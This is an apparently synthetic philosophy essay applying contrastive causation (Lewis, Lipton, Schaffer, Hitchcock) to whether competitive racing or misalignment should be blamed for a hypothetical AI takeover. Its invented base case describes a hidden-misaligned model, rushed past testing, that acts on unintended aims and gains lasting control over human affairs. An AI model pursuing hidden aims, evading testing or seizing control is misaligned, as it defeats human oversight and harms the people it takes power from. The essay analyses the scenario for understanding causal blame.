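# Contrastive causation and the blame for an AI takeover: racing or misalignment

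## The base case and the problem of choosing one cause

Contrastive causation is the view that a causal claim compares what happened with something that did not happen. On this view, a question such as "what caused the fire?" is incomplete until the people discussing it agree on a comparison. It grew out of work in the philosophy of science and language from the 1970s onwards, most of it on small everyday examples.

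It also bears on a disagreement among people who think that AI systems might one day take power from humans. Some blame the race between the companies building the systems, and others blame the technical failure to give the systems the right aims. These may be rival answers to one question or answers to different questions. An invented case in which both factors are clearly present makes it easier to tell which.

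### The base case

A company is developing a powerful AI model, and several rivals are close behind. Its managers believe that whoever releases first will take most of the market. This is an example of competitive pressure, or racing, which means incentives from rival companies or states to release a system before anyone has adequately checked it.

The model has a hidden misalignment, meaning that it pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Because of the pressure, the company hurries the release, skipping most of its testing and putting the model into wide use without proper safeguards. The model then acts on its unintended aims, and a takeover follows, in which AI systems gain lasting control over human affairs against human wishes.

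The takeover depends on both the hurry and the misalignment. Without the pressure to hurry, the company would have released the same misaligned model in stages, under testing and restrictions that would have exposed the fault in time. If the model had been aligned, with the aims its developers intended, the hurried release would have been reckless but would not have led to a takeover.

| Release | Model | Takeover? |
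|---|---|---|
| Hurried | Misaligned | Yes |
| Hurried | Aligned | No |
| Staged | Misaligned | No, because testing exposes the fault |
| Staged | Aligned | No |

In the base case, competition did not make the model misaligned. It would have been misaligned no matter how slowly the company had trained it. This stipulation keeps the two factors separate, but real cases may not satisfy it, since a company in a hurry can cut corners in training as well as in testing.

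### Both factors pass the but-for test

A natural way to look for causes is to ask, for each factor, whether the harm would have happened without it. If it would not have, the factor passes what lawyers call the but-for test. The philosopher David Lewis built a theory on the same idea in *Causation* (1973). Among the possible situations without the factor, Lewis considers those most like the actual one. If the effect is absent from them too, the factor is a cause.

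If we remove the competitive pressure from the base case and change as little else as possible, the model is still misaligned, but the company releases it in stages, the testers find the fault, and there is no takeover. If we instead keep the pressure and remove the misalignment, the company still hurries, but there is again no takeover, so the takeover depends on both factors.

The notation of causal models, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) explains, makes the tie easy to see. Let C stand for competitive pressure, H for a hurried release, M for misalignment and T for takeover, each either present or absent. The base case is then two equations:

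H := C

T := H ∧ M

The sign ":=" means that the left side depends causally on the right side, and "∧" means "and". Competition is one step further back in the causal chain than misalignment, because it works through the hurry. Otherwise the two play the same role in the equations, since swapping H and M in the second line does not change its meaning.

Asking how much of the takeover each factor produced also doesn't help us choose between them. Removing either the pressure to race or the misalignment alone prevents the whole takeover, so each could be assigned 100 percent of it.

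The but-for test also admits far more than two candidates. In a later essay, *Causal Explanation*, Lewis describes a car crash with an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an approaching car, and observes that without any one of them the crash would not have happened, or would at least have been much less likely. The causes of those causes count as well, back to the building of the road and the birth of the driver's grandmother. Likewise, the takeover depends on the electricity supply to the company's data centres and on the decision, years earlier, to found the company. Nobody would call either of these the cause of the takeover, but both pass the test just as racing and misalignment do.

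The test is also known to miss some causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of Patricia, who has a terminal disease and dies when a clerical error leads her doctors to give her too much morphine. The disease would have killed her anyway, yet almost everyone agrees that the overdose caused her death. Philosophers call this preemption, where one cause produces an effect that a backup cause would otherwise have produced.

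A race between AI companies could easily produce a similar case. If a rival had been a month away from releasing an equally dangerous model, a takeover might have followed even if the first company had held back, and its hurry would then fail the test. The base case rules this out by assuming that no second dangerous model is waiting. The test's best-known weakness therefore doesn't arise here, but the test still gives no reason to pick racing over misalignment or the reverse.

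### The match and the oxygen

People tend to treat one of several causally relevant factors as "the cause" and the rest as mere conditions, a habit philosophers call causal selection. When someone strikes a match and it lights, for example, almost anyone asked for the cause will mention the striking and hardly anyone will mention the oxygen in the air, although the match would not have lit without it. In *Causal selection and egalitarianism*, Bebb and Beebee contrast causal selection with what they call an egalitarian concept of causation, on which everything the effect depends on is equally a cause.

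People used to different surroundings might select a different cause. Hilary Putnam imagined visitors from Venus, where there is no oxygen, watching a forest fire on Earth. The forest rangers would say that lightning caused the fire, while the Venusians would say that oxygen did, and neither group would be wrong about how fires work. Schaffer's *Causal Contextualism* quotes the legal theorists Hart and Honoré on the same point. They observed that lawyers, historians and ordinary people would usually refuse to call oxygen the cause of a fire, and explained that people treat what is normal as a condition and what is abnormal as a cause.

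Experiments support at least part of this. Bebb and Beebee describe a study by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser, who gave 18 students a story about a university receptionist's pens. Administrative assistants are allowed to take the pens and professors are not, but both usually do. One morning a professor and an assistant each take one, and later the receptionist needs to write down an important message and has none left. The students tended to agree that the professor had caused the problem and to disagree that the assistant had, even though the shortage depended on both. The sample was tiny, but many later studies with other stories and other people have found the same pattern.

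It is not obvious which factor in the takeover is the match and which is the oxygen. An engineer who has always worked in a fiercely competitive industry may see the race as the oxygen, because it is always there, and the misaligned model as the match. An economist who assumes that new technology always has hidden faults may see the misalignment as the oxygen and the rush to market as the match. They could agree on everything in the table above and still name different causes.

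### Mill's complaint and Lewis's refusal

John Stuart Mill thought it was always philosophically improper to single out one condition as the cause. In *A System of Logic* (1843), he considers a person who eats a certain dish and dies. People will say that eating the dish caused the death, but the death may also have required a particular bodily constitution, a particular state of health and perhaps even a certain state of the atmosphere. For Mill, the real cause is the whole set of conditions.

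Mill also explained why the mistake is tempting. The person's constitution and health were standing states, which could have continued indefinitely without harm. Eating was an event, and death followed once it had completed the set of conditions. The last condition to arrive therefore looks more closely tied to the effect than the others, although it is not. In the base case, likewise, the misalignment was a standing feature of the model, the release was an event, and the trouble began only after the release. That may incline people to blame the hurry, but on Mill's argument the order in which the conditions arrived is no reason to do so.

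People don't consistently name the last condition as the cause, either. Mill complained of "the capricious manner in which we select from among the conditions". When a stone thrown into water sinks, people can say the cause is the earth, the stone's being near enough for the earth to attract it, or its being heavier than the same volume of water, and each answer is acceptable in conversation. People even name absences as causes. They say that an enemy surprised an army because the sentinel had left his post, although his absence did not create the enemy or put the soldiers to sleep. Skipped safety tests are an absence of this kind, and they did not give the model its aims.

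In one of Mill's examples, a chairman's casting vote decides a measure in a legislature, and people say that the chairman caused everything that resulted from the measure. No one believes that the chairman's vote contributed more than any other vote in favour. Mill says people single it out because they want to insist on the chairman's individual responsibility. Their interest in holding someone responsible comes before their choice of cause and guides it, so it would be circular to argue that something is to blame because it was the cause.

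Lewis was more relaxed about the habit of singling out one cause. He wrote that people may pick the abnormal causes, those under human control, those they think good or bad, or simply whichever ones interest them. He called these "principles of invidious discrimination" and declined to study them. His subject was the prior question of what makes something one of the causes at all. Mill reserves the word "cause" for the complete set of conditions, whereas Lewis applies it to each of them, but on either view the facts do not single out one condition as the cause.

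In the later essay, Lewis argued that if one person says the bald tyre caused the crash, another the drunkenness and a third the bad upbringing that made the driver reckless, they need not disagree about what happened. They disagree about which part of the causal history matters most for some inquiry, perhaps because it is the most remarkable, the easiest to remedy or the most blameworthy. In the base case, this would mean that the person who blames racing and the person who blames misalignment have the same beliefs about the takeover but different purposes in discussing it. This diagnosis is plausible, but it does not explain how a purpose leads someone to pick one factor instead of another.

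### Asking "rather than what?"

The philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatics of Explanation*, discussed Norwood Russell Hanson's example of a death on the road. A physician attributes the death to multiple haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to a defect in the brakes, and a town planner to the tall shrubbery at the turning. Van Fraassen argued that these people differ in what they hold fixed as well as in what interests them. The planner takes the bad brakes as given and considers what would have happened without the shrubbery, while the carriage-builder takes the shrubbery as given and considers better brakes. Nobody can do both at once, because each varies what the other holds fixed.

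If the choice of cause depends on the alternative that a speaker has in mind, the speaker can state that alternative in the question. A why-question that includes a "rather than" in this way is called contrastive. Lewis gives the example of asking why he visited Melbourne in 1979 rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington. The right answer is that Monash University, in Melbourne, invited him. His liking for places with good friends, good philosophy and plenty of trains was also among the causes of his trip, but it doesn't answer the question, because it would equally have been among the causes of a trip to Oxford. Philosophers call the alternative that follows "rather than", which did not happen, the foil.

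The idea has several sources. In the 1970s, Fred Dretske noticed that merely stressing a different word can change whether a causal claim sounds true. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the example, Susan steals a bike from a shop so well guarded that anyone who stole anything from it would be arrested. "Susan's *stealing* the bike caused her arrest" sounds true, but "Susan's stealing *the bike* caused her arrest" sounds false, because she would also have been arrested for stealing a canoe.

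Van Fraassen made the corresponding point about questions. Someone who asks "Why did Adam eat the apple?" may want to know why Adam ate it rather than someone else, why he ate the apple rather than some other fruit, or why he ate it instead of handing it back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" answers the last question well but the second poorly, since a hungry man could have eaten another fruit. Van Fraassen credited the point to unpublished work that Bengt Hansson had circulated in 1974, and noted that Alan Garfinkel and Jon Dorling had made it too.

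In *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories*, Sober retells Garfinkel's example of the bank robber Willie Sutton. Explaining why Sutton robbed banks rather than sweet shops is different from explaining why he robbed banks rather than painting them pink. Sober reports that Dretske, van Fraassen and Garfinkel all held that every explanation has a contrast of this kind. He does not assume this himself, and the weaker claim that many explanations have one is enough for the takeover case.

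Philosophers studied causal claims and why-questions almost entirely separately until 1996, when Christopher Hitchcock set out to treat them together in *The Role of Contrast in Causal and Explanatory Claims*. Peter Lipton and Jonathan Schaffer developed the two fullest accounts of how a contrast picks out a cause, Lipton for explanation and Schaffer for causation itself.

Someone who asks only why the takeover happened has not named a foil. In the base case, the two obvious foils are a staged release and an aligned model. Why did the company hurry out a misaligned model, with a takeover following, rather than release the same model in stages? And why did this happen rather than the hurried release of an aligned model?

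## How each question selects a different cause

The natural answer is competitive pressure when the foil is a staged release of the same model, and misalignment when the foil is an equally hurried release of an aligned model. Philosophers have proposed two rules that give these answers. The older rule is to start from the foil and look for a cause that is missing from its history. The newer one is to imagine an alternative to the cause and work out whether the foil would then have happened.

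### The difference condition

Suppose the plants in front of a house are doing badly while the ones behind it thrive. If the soil is the same in both places but only the plants at the back get steady light, the light explains the difference and the soil can't, however much soil matters to plants. Lipton (1992), in *Causation Outside the Law*, uses this example to introduce what he calls the difference condition. To explain why one thing happened rather than another (the foil), we must cite a cause of what happened that has "no corresponding factor in the history of the foil".

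Lipton admits in *Making a Difference* that he has no general definition of which absence counts as "corresponding", but he thinks it is usually clear in practice. The invitation from Monash explains why Lewis went to Melbourne rather than Oxford only if Oxford did not invite him as well. The lack of an invitation from Cambridge is irrelevant. The correspondence is clear enough in the base case, where the pressure on the company in the actual history corresponds to the pressure, or lack of it, on the same company in the imagined one.

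Lipton's main example comes from Hart and Honoré. A famine strikes India after a drought, when the government has not built up food reserves. A peasant says the drought caused the famine. The World Food Authority says the lack of reserves caused it, and treats the drought as a mere condition. Hart and Honoré thought the two disagree about what is normal. The peasant takes the government's policy for granted, so the drought stands out, while the Authority compares India with countries that do keep reserves.

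Lipton rejects this diagnosis, because each factor could still explain the famine even if droughts and empty granaries were both normal. In his view, the peasant and the officials are answering different questions. The peasant wants to know why there is a famine this year rather than in other years. India had no reserves in those years either, but it also had no drought, so the answer is the drought. The officials want to know why there is a famine in India rather than in other countries. If some of those countries had the same drought but had food in store, the answer is India's lack of reserves.

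The takeover needed both the misalignment and the competitive pressure, just as the famine needed both the drought and the lack of reserves. If we ask why the actual release happened rather than a staged release of the same model, the misalignment can't explain it, because both histories include it. The competitive pressure can, because it is missing from the history of the staged release. If we ask instead why the actual release happened rather than an equally hurried release of an aligned model, the pressure is common to both histories and the misalignment is the difference.

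The condition also rules out many of the trivial candidates that pass the but-for test. The electricity supply to the data centres and the founding of the company are part of the history of the takeover and of both foils, so they explain neither contrast.

Lewis had proposed instead that to explain why E happened rather than F, we should cite a cause of E that would not have been a cause of F if F had happened. Lipton objects that this rule is too easy to satisfy when E and F could both have happened. Suppose that Egypt had no food reserves either, but escaped the famine. India's lack of reserves would not have been a cause of a famine in Egypt, so on Lewis's rule it explains why the famine was in India rather than Egypt. But it can't explain that, because Egypt lacked reserves too.

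The objection matters for any industry in which everyone is racing. Suppose two companies under equal pressure both rush out a model, and only one model takes power. On Lewis's rule, the pressure on the company that made it explains why its model took power rather than the other company's. On Lipton's rule it does not, because the other company was under the same pressure. Lipton's answer seems right. Racing might explain why both companies hurried, but something else must explain why only one release ended in a takeover.

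The missing food reserves create a small problem for Lipton. His official wording requires the explanatory factor to be present in the actual history and absent from the foil's, but the reserves are absent from the actual history and present in the foil's. Lavelle, Botterill and Lock (2012), in *Contrastive Explanation and the Many Absences Problem*, amend the condition to allow differences in either direction. They point out that we can always turn a contrast around. If one person dives into the sea to help a struggling swimmer and another stays on the beach, the same difference explains why the first dived in (she is confident in the water) and why the second stayed behind (he is not). The takeover case needs the amendment too, because one difference between a hurried and a staged release is the testing that the company skipped.

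Lipton adds that a cause must make its effect significantly more likely. His example is a driver who speeds for a while, slows to a normal speed, and then collides with a lorry at an intersection. Without the speeding, the driver would have reached the intersection at a different moment and missed the lorry. But the speeding did not make a crash there any more likely, so we don't call it a cause. Racing and misalignment both meet this requirement in the base case, since each made a takeover much more likely given the other. A factor that changed only the release date, without changing the risk, would not meet it.

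### Foils that never happened

In the famine example, the contrasts are real, since there were other years and other countries without a famine. In the base case, no one ever released the model in stages and no aligned version of it ever existed, so the difference condition compares the actual history with a hypothetical one.

Lavelle and her co-authors call a contrast compatible when the event and the foil could both have happened, as when one of two people who ate the same meal gets food poisoning. We can then compare two actual histories. In an incompatible contrast, the event rules out the foil, so we have to construct the foil's history. The contrasts in the base case are incompatible, because the company could not release the same model both in a hurry and in stages.

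Lipton concedes that his rule works smoothly only when there are two actual cases. The mercury in a thermometer rises rather than falls because the temperature rises, but there is no second thermometer in which the mercury fell. A particle is deflected rather than going straight because it passes through a field, but there is no second particle that went straight. In both examples the cause made the difference, but it isn't clear what it would mean for a corresponding cause to be missing from a case that never happened.

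He suggests that actual foils are often substitutes for imaginary ones. When we ask why Smith rather than Jones developed paresis, a paralysis that untreated syphilis can lead to, we would ideally compare Smith with himself in a world as similar as possible in which he stayed healthy. We can't observe that world, so we look at Jones instead. In the takeover case there is no substitute, so we have to reason about the imaginary case directly.

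That means asking what would have been different earlier if the takeover had not happened, and this question is too general to answer easily. There might have been less competition, or the model might have been aligned. Lipton finds the same vagueness in the example of a famine in India. If there had been no famine, that might have been because the rains came or because the government had stored enough food.

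A specific foil removes much of the vagueness, because we hold fixed whatever the foil has in common with what happened. If we ask why the famine happened this year rather than in other years, we hold fixed the lack of reserves, and if we ask why it happened in India rather than in other countries with a drought, we hold fixed the drought. When we compare the takeover with a staged release of the same model, we hold fixed the misalignment and look for the cause in the speed of the release and whatever produced it. When we compare it with an equally hurried release of an aligned model, we hold fixed the hurry and look for a difference in the model.

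### A relation with four places

Lipton's condition is about explanation, whereas Schaffer argues that causation itself involves contrasts. On the traditional view, causation is a relation between two things, a cause and an effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways of adding a third. Some philosophers add a foil for the effect, and others, building on Hitchcock's work, add an alternative to the cause. Schaffer adds both, so that a full causal claim has four places:

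c rather than c* causes e rather than e*

Here c is the cause, c* is its alternative, e is the effect and e* is the foil. Schaffer's rough test is that a claim of this form is true if e* would have occurred had c* occurred.

He illustrates this with a railway switch that has three settings. The broken setting sends the train down a broken track, where it would derail, the local setting sends it slowly to the station, and the express setting sends it there quickly. Someone chooses local, and the passengers arrive safely. Choosing local rather than broken caused them to arrive, because they would otherwise have derailed, but choosing local rather than express did not, because they would have arrived anyway.

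The local setting did make a difference compared with express, but only to how quickly the passengers arrived. To get a true claim, we have to match the alternative to the cause with the right foil:

| Cause and its alternative | Caused a slow arrival rather than a swift one? | Caused a slow arrival rather than a derailment? |
|---|---|---|
| Local rather than express | Yes | No |
| Local rather than broken | No | Yes |

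The switch was set only once and there was only one arrival, so the four verdicts can't be about four different pairs of events. Schaffer likewise treats stress as a sign of which alternative the speaker has in mind, which would explain why it mattered which word we stressed in the case of Susan's stolen bike. In the base case, there was one release, a hurried release of a misaligned model. Someone who stresses the hurry is comparing that release with a slower release of the same model, and someone who stresses the misalignment is comparing it with the release of a different model.

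The alternative to the cause also matters when a factor comes in degrees. Weber and De Bal (2015), in *Contrastive Causation in Genetics and in Physics*, give the example of guinea pigs, whose colour depends on a pair of genes. Those with BB or Bb are black, and those with bb are white. Having BB rather than bb causes a guinea pig to be black, but having BB rather than Bb does not, because it would have been black either way.

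Competition may work in the same way. Suppose a company hurries whenever it has at least one close rival. Having five close rivals rather than none then causes it to hurry, but having five rather than four does not. "Racing caused the takeover" is therefore incomplete until we know which alternative level of competition the speaker has in mind. The base case compares strong pressure with pressure too weak to make the company hurry. To find out whether a modest reduction in competition would have prevented the takeover, we would need to test a different claim.

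Schaffer's test also requires a rule about what to keep the same when we imagine the alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains Lewis's rule, which is to keep the past as it was until the imagined change, or just before it, and then let events unfold. We should not reason backwards to what must have happened earlier to produce the change, because we could then mistake side effects for causes.

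Suppose, for example, that the competitive pressure also led the company to spend heavily on advertising. On Lewis's rule, we take away the advertising and leave the pressure in place, and the takeover still happens. If we instead inferred that a company that advertised less must have been under less pressure, and so would have released the model in stages and prevented the takeover, we would wrongly count advertising as a cause. Similarly, when we imagine that the model was aligned, we change its aims and leave the pressure as it was, rather than supposing that the company must have been more careful and had more time for testing.

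Lipton does reason backwards, since he asks what would have been different earlier if the effect had not happened. The two philosophers don't contradict each other, because they use the reasoning for different purposes. We can look back from a foil to find candidates for the difference, then change a candidate and reason forwards to check whether the foil would have followed.

### The base case against three foils

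We can run the check on the takeover by adding one line to the earlier equations. As before, C stands for competitive pressure, H for a hurried release, M for misalignment and T for takeover. Let F mean that the testers find the fault in time, and let "¬" mean "not".

H := C

F := M ∧ ¬H

T := M ∧ H

The new line means that the testers find the fault if the model has one and the company does not hurry. By the but-for test, removing either C or M prevents the takeover, but the two removals lead to different foils. Without C, H is absent and F is present, so the foil is the staged release of the same model. Without M, H is still present and F is absent, so the foil is the hurried release of an aligned model.

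The table gives the result for each factor against three foils. The third foil is any outcome without a takeover.

| Foil | Would it have happened without the competitive pressure? | Would it have happened with an aligned model? | Selected cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A staged release of the same misaligned model, in which testers find the fault and there is no takeover | Yes | No, because the company would still have hurried | Racing |
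| An equally hurried release of an aligned model, with no takeover | No, because the release would have been staged and the model misaligned | Yes | Misalignment |
| No takeover | Yes | Yes | Both |

The difference condition gives the same verdicts for the two specific foils, and so does Lewis's rule, despite its trouble with Egypt. Competitive pressure would have been a cause of a hurried release of an aligned model, but not of a staged release. Misalignment would have been a cause of the testers finding a fault, but not of a harmless launch. So the selection in the base case doesn't depend on which of the three accounts is correct.

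The third foil, "no takeover", rules out very few causes. Racing and misalignment both count, but so, once again, does the electricity supply, since there would have been no takeover without it. Someone who asks only why there was a takeover, meaning "rather than no takeover", is therefore back with the but-for test and its long list of causes. This foil also covers several different possibilities, which creates further difficulties.

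The table shows which factor answers the question for each of the two specific foils. Philosophers disagree about whether the other factor was also a cause of the takeover, and the table does not settle that.

The rules can give different answers when the foil differs from the actual history in both respects. Suppose someone asks why there was a takeover rather than a staged release of an aligned model, which is perhaps what most people would have wanted. Both factors are missing from the foil's history, so both seem to count as causes under the difference condition. But neither passes Schaffer's test alone. Without the pressure, the company would have staged the release of a model that was still misaligned, and with an aligned model, it would still have hurried. Changing both factors produces the foil. Lipton says his account leaves open how to treat cases with several differences. For this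 foil, the sensible answer seems to be the combination of racing and misalignment, since either one alone explains only part of the contrast.

### Comparing an outcome with a decision

A person might argue that racing is to blame by asking why AI development led to a catastrophe rather than a cautious deployment. This question contrasts an outcome with an action, though it sounds like a comparison with a staged release. The two can occur together, because a company can deploy a model cautiously and still have a catastrophe if its tests miss the fault.

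One way to make the halves match is to compare two decisions, and ask why the company hurried rather than being cautious. In the base case, the answer is competitive pressure. Misalignment cannot be the answer because M does not appear in the equation for H, so the company would have hurried with an aligned model too. But this question is about the company's behaviour and not the takeover, so the answer is not evidence that racing matters more to the takeover than misalignment does.

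The other way is to compare two outcomes by asking why the release ended in a takeover rather than in the testers finding the fault in time. Racing is still the answer, but this time we choose it over misalignment, which was also a cause of the takeover. We set misalignment aside because the model is just as misaligned in the outcome where the testers find the fault.

Comparing outcomes also brings out an assumption that the original question hides, namely that caution would have worked. The base case includes this assumption, but a real case might not. Suppose that the misalignment was so well hidden that no amount of testing would have exposed it, and that the restrictions on a staged release would not have contained the model. The last equation would then become

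T := M

and the takeover would happen whether or not the company hurried. Competition would still explain why the company hurried rather than being cautious. It would no longer explain why there was a takeover rather than a safe outcome, because a cautious release would have ended in the same way. The person who asks about "catastrophe rather than a cautious deployment" could easily miss this, and treat an explanation of the hurry as an explanation of the catastrophe.

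The question about misalignment also needs rewording, because "Why was there a takeover rather than an aligned model?" compares an outcome with a feature of a model. The question that compares two outcomes is why the hurried release led to a takeover rather than being reckless but harmless.

### Does the foil already name its answer?

A sceptic might object that the contrast tells us nothing about the world, because the person asking has put the answer into the question. If we ask why something happened rather than a slower release, the answer will naturally be whatever made the release fast. If we ask why it happened rather than the release of an aligned model, the answer will be misalignment.

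This objection to selecting racing is mistaken. The foil specifies a kind of release without mentioning competition. Whether weaker competition would have led to that kind of release is a separate factual question. In the base case, we answered it by stipulating the equation H := C, but in a real case someone would have to find out whether that equation was true.

It could easily be false. The managers might have been overconfident, so sure that their model was safe that they thought more testing would be a waste of money. Or they might have been ignorant, because no one in the company knew that a model could have unintended aims that only long testing would reveal. Let K stand for either state of mind. If K was the real reason for the hurry, then the correct equation is

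H := K

and the company would have hurried even with no rivals at all. The foil is still a staged release of the same model, but the answer is now overconfidence or ignorance. Racing fails the test even if the industry was fiercely competitive at the time.

There is also a mixed case, in which the pressure and the overconfidence are both present and each would have been enough to make the company hurry:

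H := C ∨ K

The sign "∨" means "or". If we take away either the competition or the managers' overconfidence, the other still makes them hurry. Neither factor alone passes Schaffer's rough test, although it would be odd to conclude that neither had anything to do with the hurry. Lewis's case of several assassins who shoot a victim at the same moment has the same structure, and he thought our judgements about such cases were too unclear to test a theory. In the mixed case of the takeover, reducing competition would not have been enough to bring about a staged release.

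In an example from Lavelle and colleagues, Clover leaves the milk out of the fridge and it goes off. She explains that she always puts it back, but that morning she got a phone call with news of a job interview and was so excited that she forgot. It is true that the milk went off because Clover did not put it back. But they suggest it may be a better explanation that the milk went off because of the phone call, since she would have remembered without it. The two explanations are compatible, because the call is an earlier point at which events could have gone differently.

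In the base case, the hurried release is like leaving the milk out, and the competition is like the phone call. "Because the company hurried" nearly repeats the contrast between a hurried and a staged release. "Because of competitive pressure" names an earlier cause, and it is true only if the company would have staged the release without that pressure, as Clover would have put the milk away without the call. If Clover often forgot the milk on quiet mornings too, we would doubt her excuse. We should likewise doubt a company that blamed its rivals if it had also skipped its tests when it had no rivals.

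Lavelle and her co-authors check such claims with what they call the test of difference closure. We change what happened to match the foil in the suspected respect, then see whether the foil's outcome follows. Their example is a housekeeper who failed to water a plant that then died. The plant already had botrytis, a disease that would have killed it even if it had been watered, so the missing water does not explain the death. For the takeover, closing the difference would mean removing the competitive pressure and seeing whether the company still skipped its tests.

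No one could do this with the actual takeover, but investigators could look for evidence from similar cases, such as how the company tested its models before it had close rivals, or how other companies behaved under the same pressure. If many of those companies released their models in stages, pressure alone would not explain why this one hurried and they did not. Investigators could also check the managers' records, where a message such as "we would run these tests if we had another six months" would support competition as the cause, while "these tests are pointless" would support overconfidence.

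The objection is stronger against the selection of misalignment. When we ask why there was a takeover rather than a harmless release of an aligned model, the phrase "an aligned model" directly specifies the absence of misalignment, not some further thing that misalignment might or might not have caused. We can therefore tell from the question alone that the models differ in alignment.

The answer still depends partly on whether an aligned model would have been harmless in the same hurried release. The base case guarantees that it would have been, but in a real case it might not have been. For example, if the company's security was poor enough, thieves could have stolen the aligned model and retrained it with dangerous aims, and there might have been a takeover anyway. But there is less to find out here than in the case of racing, where we also need to know what made the company hurry.

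The difference arises because competition is one step further back in the causal chain than misalignment. The counterpart of competition would be whatever made the model misaligned, such as a mistake in how the company trained it. Someone who wanted an equally informative answer about the model could ask why it was misaligned rather than aligned, and "misalignment" would not answer that question.

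A foil can also reveal less of the answer. In the famine example, "rather than in other countries" does not mention food reserves, and someone had to discover that those countries differed from India in having them. Lipton regards this as an advantage of actual foils. They let us hold fixed everything the two cases share, even if we don't yet know all of it.

Suppose the company had rushed out several earlier models under the same pressure and none had done any harm. We could ask why this release ended in a takeover when the earlier ones did not. The pressure and the rush were common to all the releases, so they can't be the answer. Misalignment might be the answer if the earlier models were aligned, but we can't tell that from the question alone. An investigator might find that they were just as misaligned but not capable enough to take power.

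## When a contrast covers several possibilities

Each foil so far has described a fairly definite kind of release, but people are rarely that specific. They say that the company should not have hurried, or should have been more careful, and there are many ways of doing either. Some of them would have prevented the takeover and others would not. If an alternative includes both kinds, we may be unable to say whether hurrying made a takeover more or less likely. Hitchcock explains why in his work on causes and chances.

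### Raising a chance relative to something

In the base case, a hurried release of the misaligned model makes a takeover certain and a staged release rules it out. Real causes are seldom so reliable. Smoking causes lung cancer, although many smokers never get it and some non-smokers do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) surveys theories designed for such cases, whose central idea is that causes change the probabilities of their effects. In the simplest version, C causes E if E is more likely with C than without it:

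P(E | C) > P(E | ¬C)

Here "P(E | C)" means the probability of E given C.

The comparison is fair only if other relevant factors are the same on both sides. Hitchcock (1993), in *A Generalized Probabilistic Theory of Causal Relevance*, gives the example of asbestos. If smokers were much less likely than non-smokers to be exposed to asbestos, they could get less lung cancer overall, even though smoking increased the risk for both exposed and unexposed people. The safety record of AI models could mislead us in the same way. If the companies that hurried mostly had weak models, which could not take power whatever their aims, hurried releases might look safer than staged ones. We would have to compare models of similar capability.

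However, we should not hold everything fixed. If smoking causes cancer only by polluting the lungs, comparing smokers and non-smokers with equally polluted lungs would make smoking look harmless. Competitive pressure works through the hurry, so we must let the hurry vary when we ask whether the pressure raises the risk.

Even with the right factors held fixed, "¬C" is ambiguous, because a cause can be absent in more than one way. Hitchcock, in *Do All and Only Causes Raise the Probabilities of Effects?*, discusses Deborah Rosen's example of a golfer who slices her shot badly. The ball flies to the right, hits a tree trunk and bounces into the hole. The slice made a hole-in-one less likely than if she had hit the ball squarely, but more likely than if she had not swung at all.

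Hitchcock thinks neither alternative is the correct one. The slice caused the hole-in-one relative to not swinging, but not relative to a square hit. If we have the square hit in mind, we say the ball went in *despite* the slice. The speaker chooses which alternative to consider, but whether the slice raised the chance of a hole-in-one relative to that alternative is a matter of fact.

Raising the chance of an effect is also not quite the same as causing it. In another of Hitchcock's examples, two gunmen shoot at a vase, and each has a 50 percent chance of hitting it. The first hits and the second misses. The second shot raises the chance that the vase will break from 50 to 75 percent, but it does not break the vase. Hitchcock considers several ways to defend the probabilistic theory against this example and finds none of them fully persuasive.

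The same could happen if two companies rushed out misaligned models and only one model took power. The other company's haste would have raised the chance of a takeover without causing the one that happened. The base case avoids this problem because it has only one dangerous model.

### The moderate dose

The main example in Hitchcock's 1993 paper comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. Researchers are testing a drug that has toxic side effects in large doses and want to know whether a moderate dose helps people recover. They divide thirty patients at random into three groups of ten. The chance of recovery is 0.2 with a placebo, 0.4 with a moderate dose and 0.9 with a strong dose.

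A patient's chance of recovery is 0.2 with a placebo, 0.4 with a moderate dose and 0.9 with a strong dose. The moderate dose clearly helps compared with the placebo, since it doubles the chance of recovery. But the simplest probabilistic theory compares the moderate dose with its absence, which includes both the placebo and the strong dose. If those two are equally likely, the chance of recovery without a moderate dose is the average of 0.2 and 0.9, or 0.55. This is higher than 0.4, so the theory implies that a moderate dose prevents recovery. A doctor would be foolish to withhold the moderate dose for this reason from a patient who could not afford the strong one.

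The result changes with the mix of alternatives. Let p be the probability that a patient gets the placebo and s the probability that a patient gets the strong dose. The moderate dose counts as a cause of recovery only if

0.4 > (0.2p + 0.9s) / (p + s)

Multiplying both sides by p + s gives

0.4p + 0.4s > 0.2p + 0.9s

and therefore

0.2p > 0.5s, or p/s > 5/2

So the moderate dose counts as a cause of recovery only if a placebo is more than two and a half times as likely as a strong dose. Hitchcock remarks that the manufacturer would have to tell doctors that moderate doses work as long as they prescribe at least five placebos for every two strong doses. That is absurd, because how well a moderate dose works depends on the drug's chemistry and the patient's body, not on how often doctors prescribe something else.

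Philosophers call this the problem of disjunctive factors. A disjunction is a statement with "or" in it. Here, "not a moderate dose" means "a placebo or a strong dose", and those two have very different effects. Hitchcock (1996), in *Farewell to Binary Causation*, argues that the problem arises for any theory on which causation relates only a cause and an effect, not just for theories about probability. The problem also affects the but-for test, because we can't work out what would have happened without the moderate dose until we know what the patient would have received instead.

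Humphreys proposed that every cause has a neutral state we should compare it with. For the drug, this is the placebo, which gives the right answer. But Hitchcock doubts that every cause has a suitable one. If the neutral state for blood pressure is zero, for example, then a dangerously high blood pressure of 180/120 causes survival, because people with no blood pressure are dead. If the neutral state is instead the healthiest level, say 120/80, then healthy blood pressure has no effect on survival, because we are comparing it with itself.

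Ellery Eells suggested holding fixed what each patient would have received instead. But the researchers assigned the patients at random, so a patient who didn't get the moderate dose would have been equally likely to get either of the others. The average is 0.55 again, so the moderate dose still seems to prevent recovery. Hitchcock reports that Eells does not find this result counterintuitive, but it is hard to see how a doctor could use it.

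The statisticians Paul Holland and Donald Rubin came closer to Hitchcock's own view. On their approach, a causal claim has to specify the alternative. For example, a moderate dose raises the chance of recovery relative to a placebo and lowers it relative to a strong dose. This adds one of the two extra places in Schaffer's relation, the alternative to the cause.

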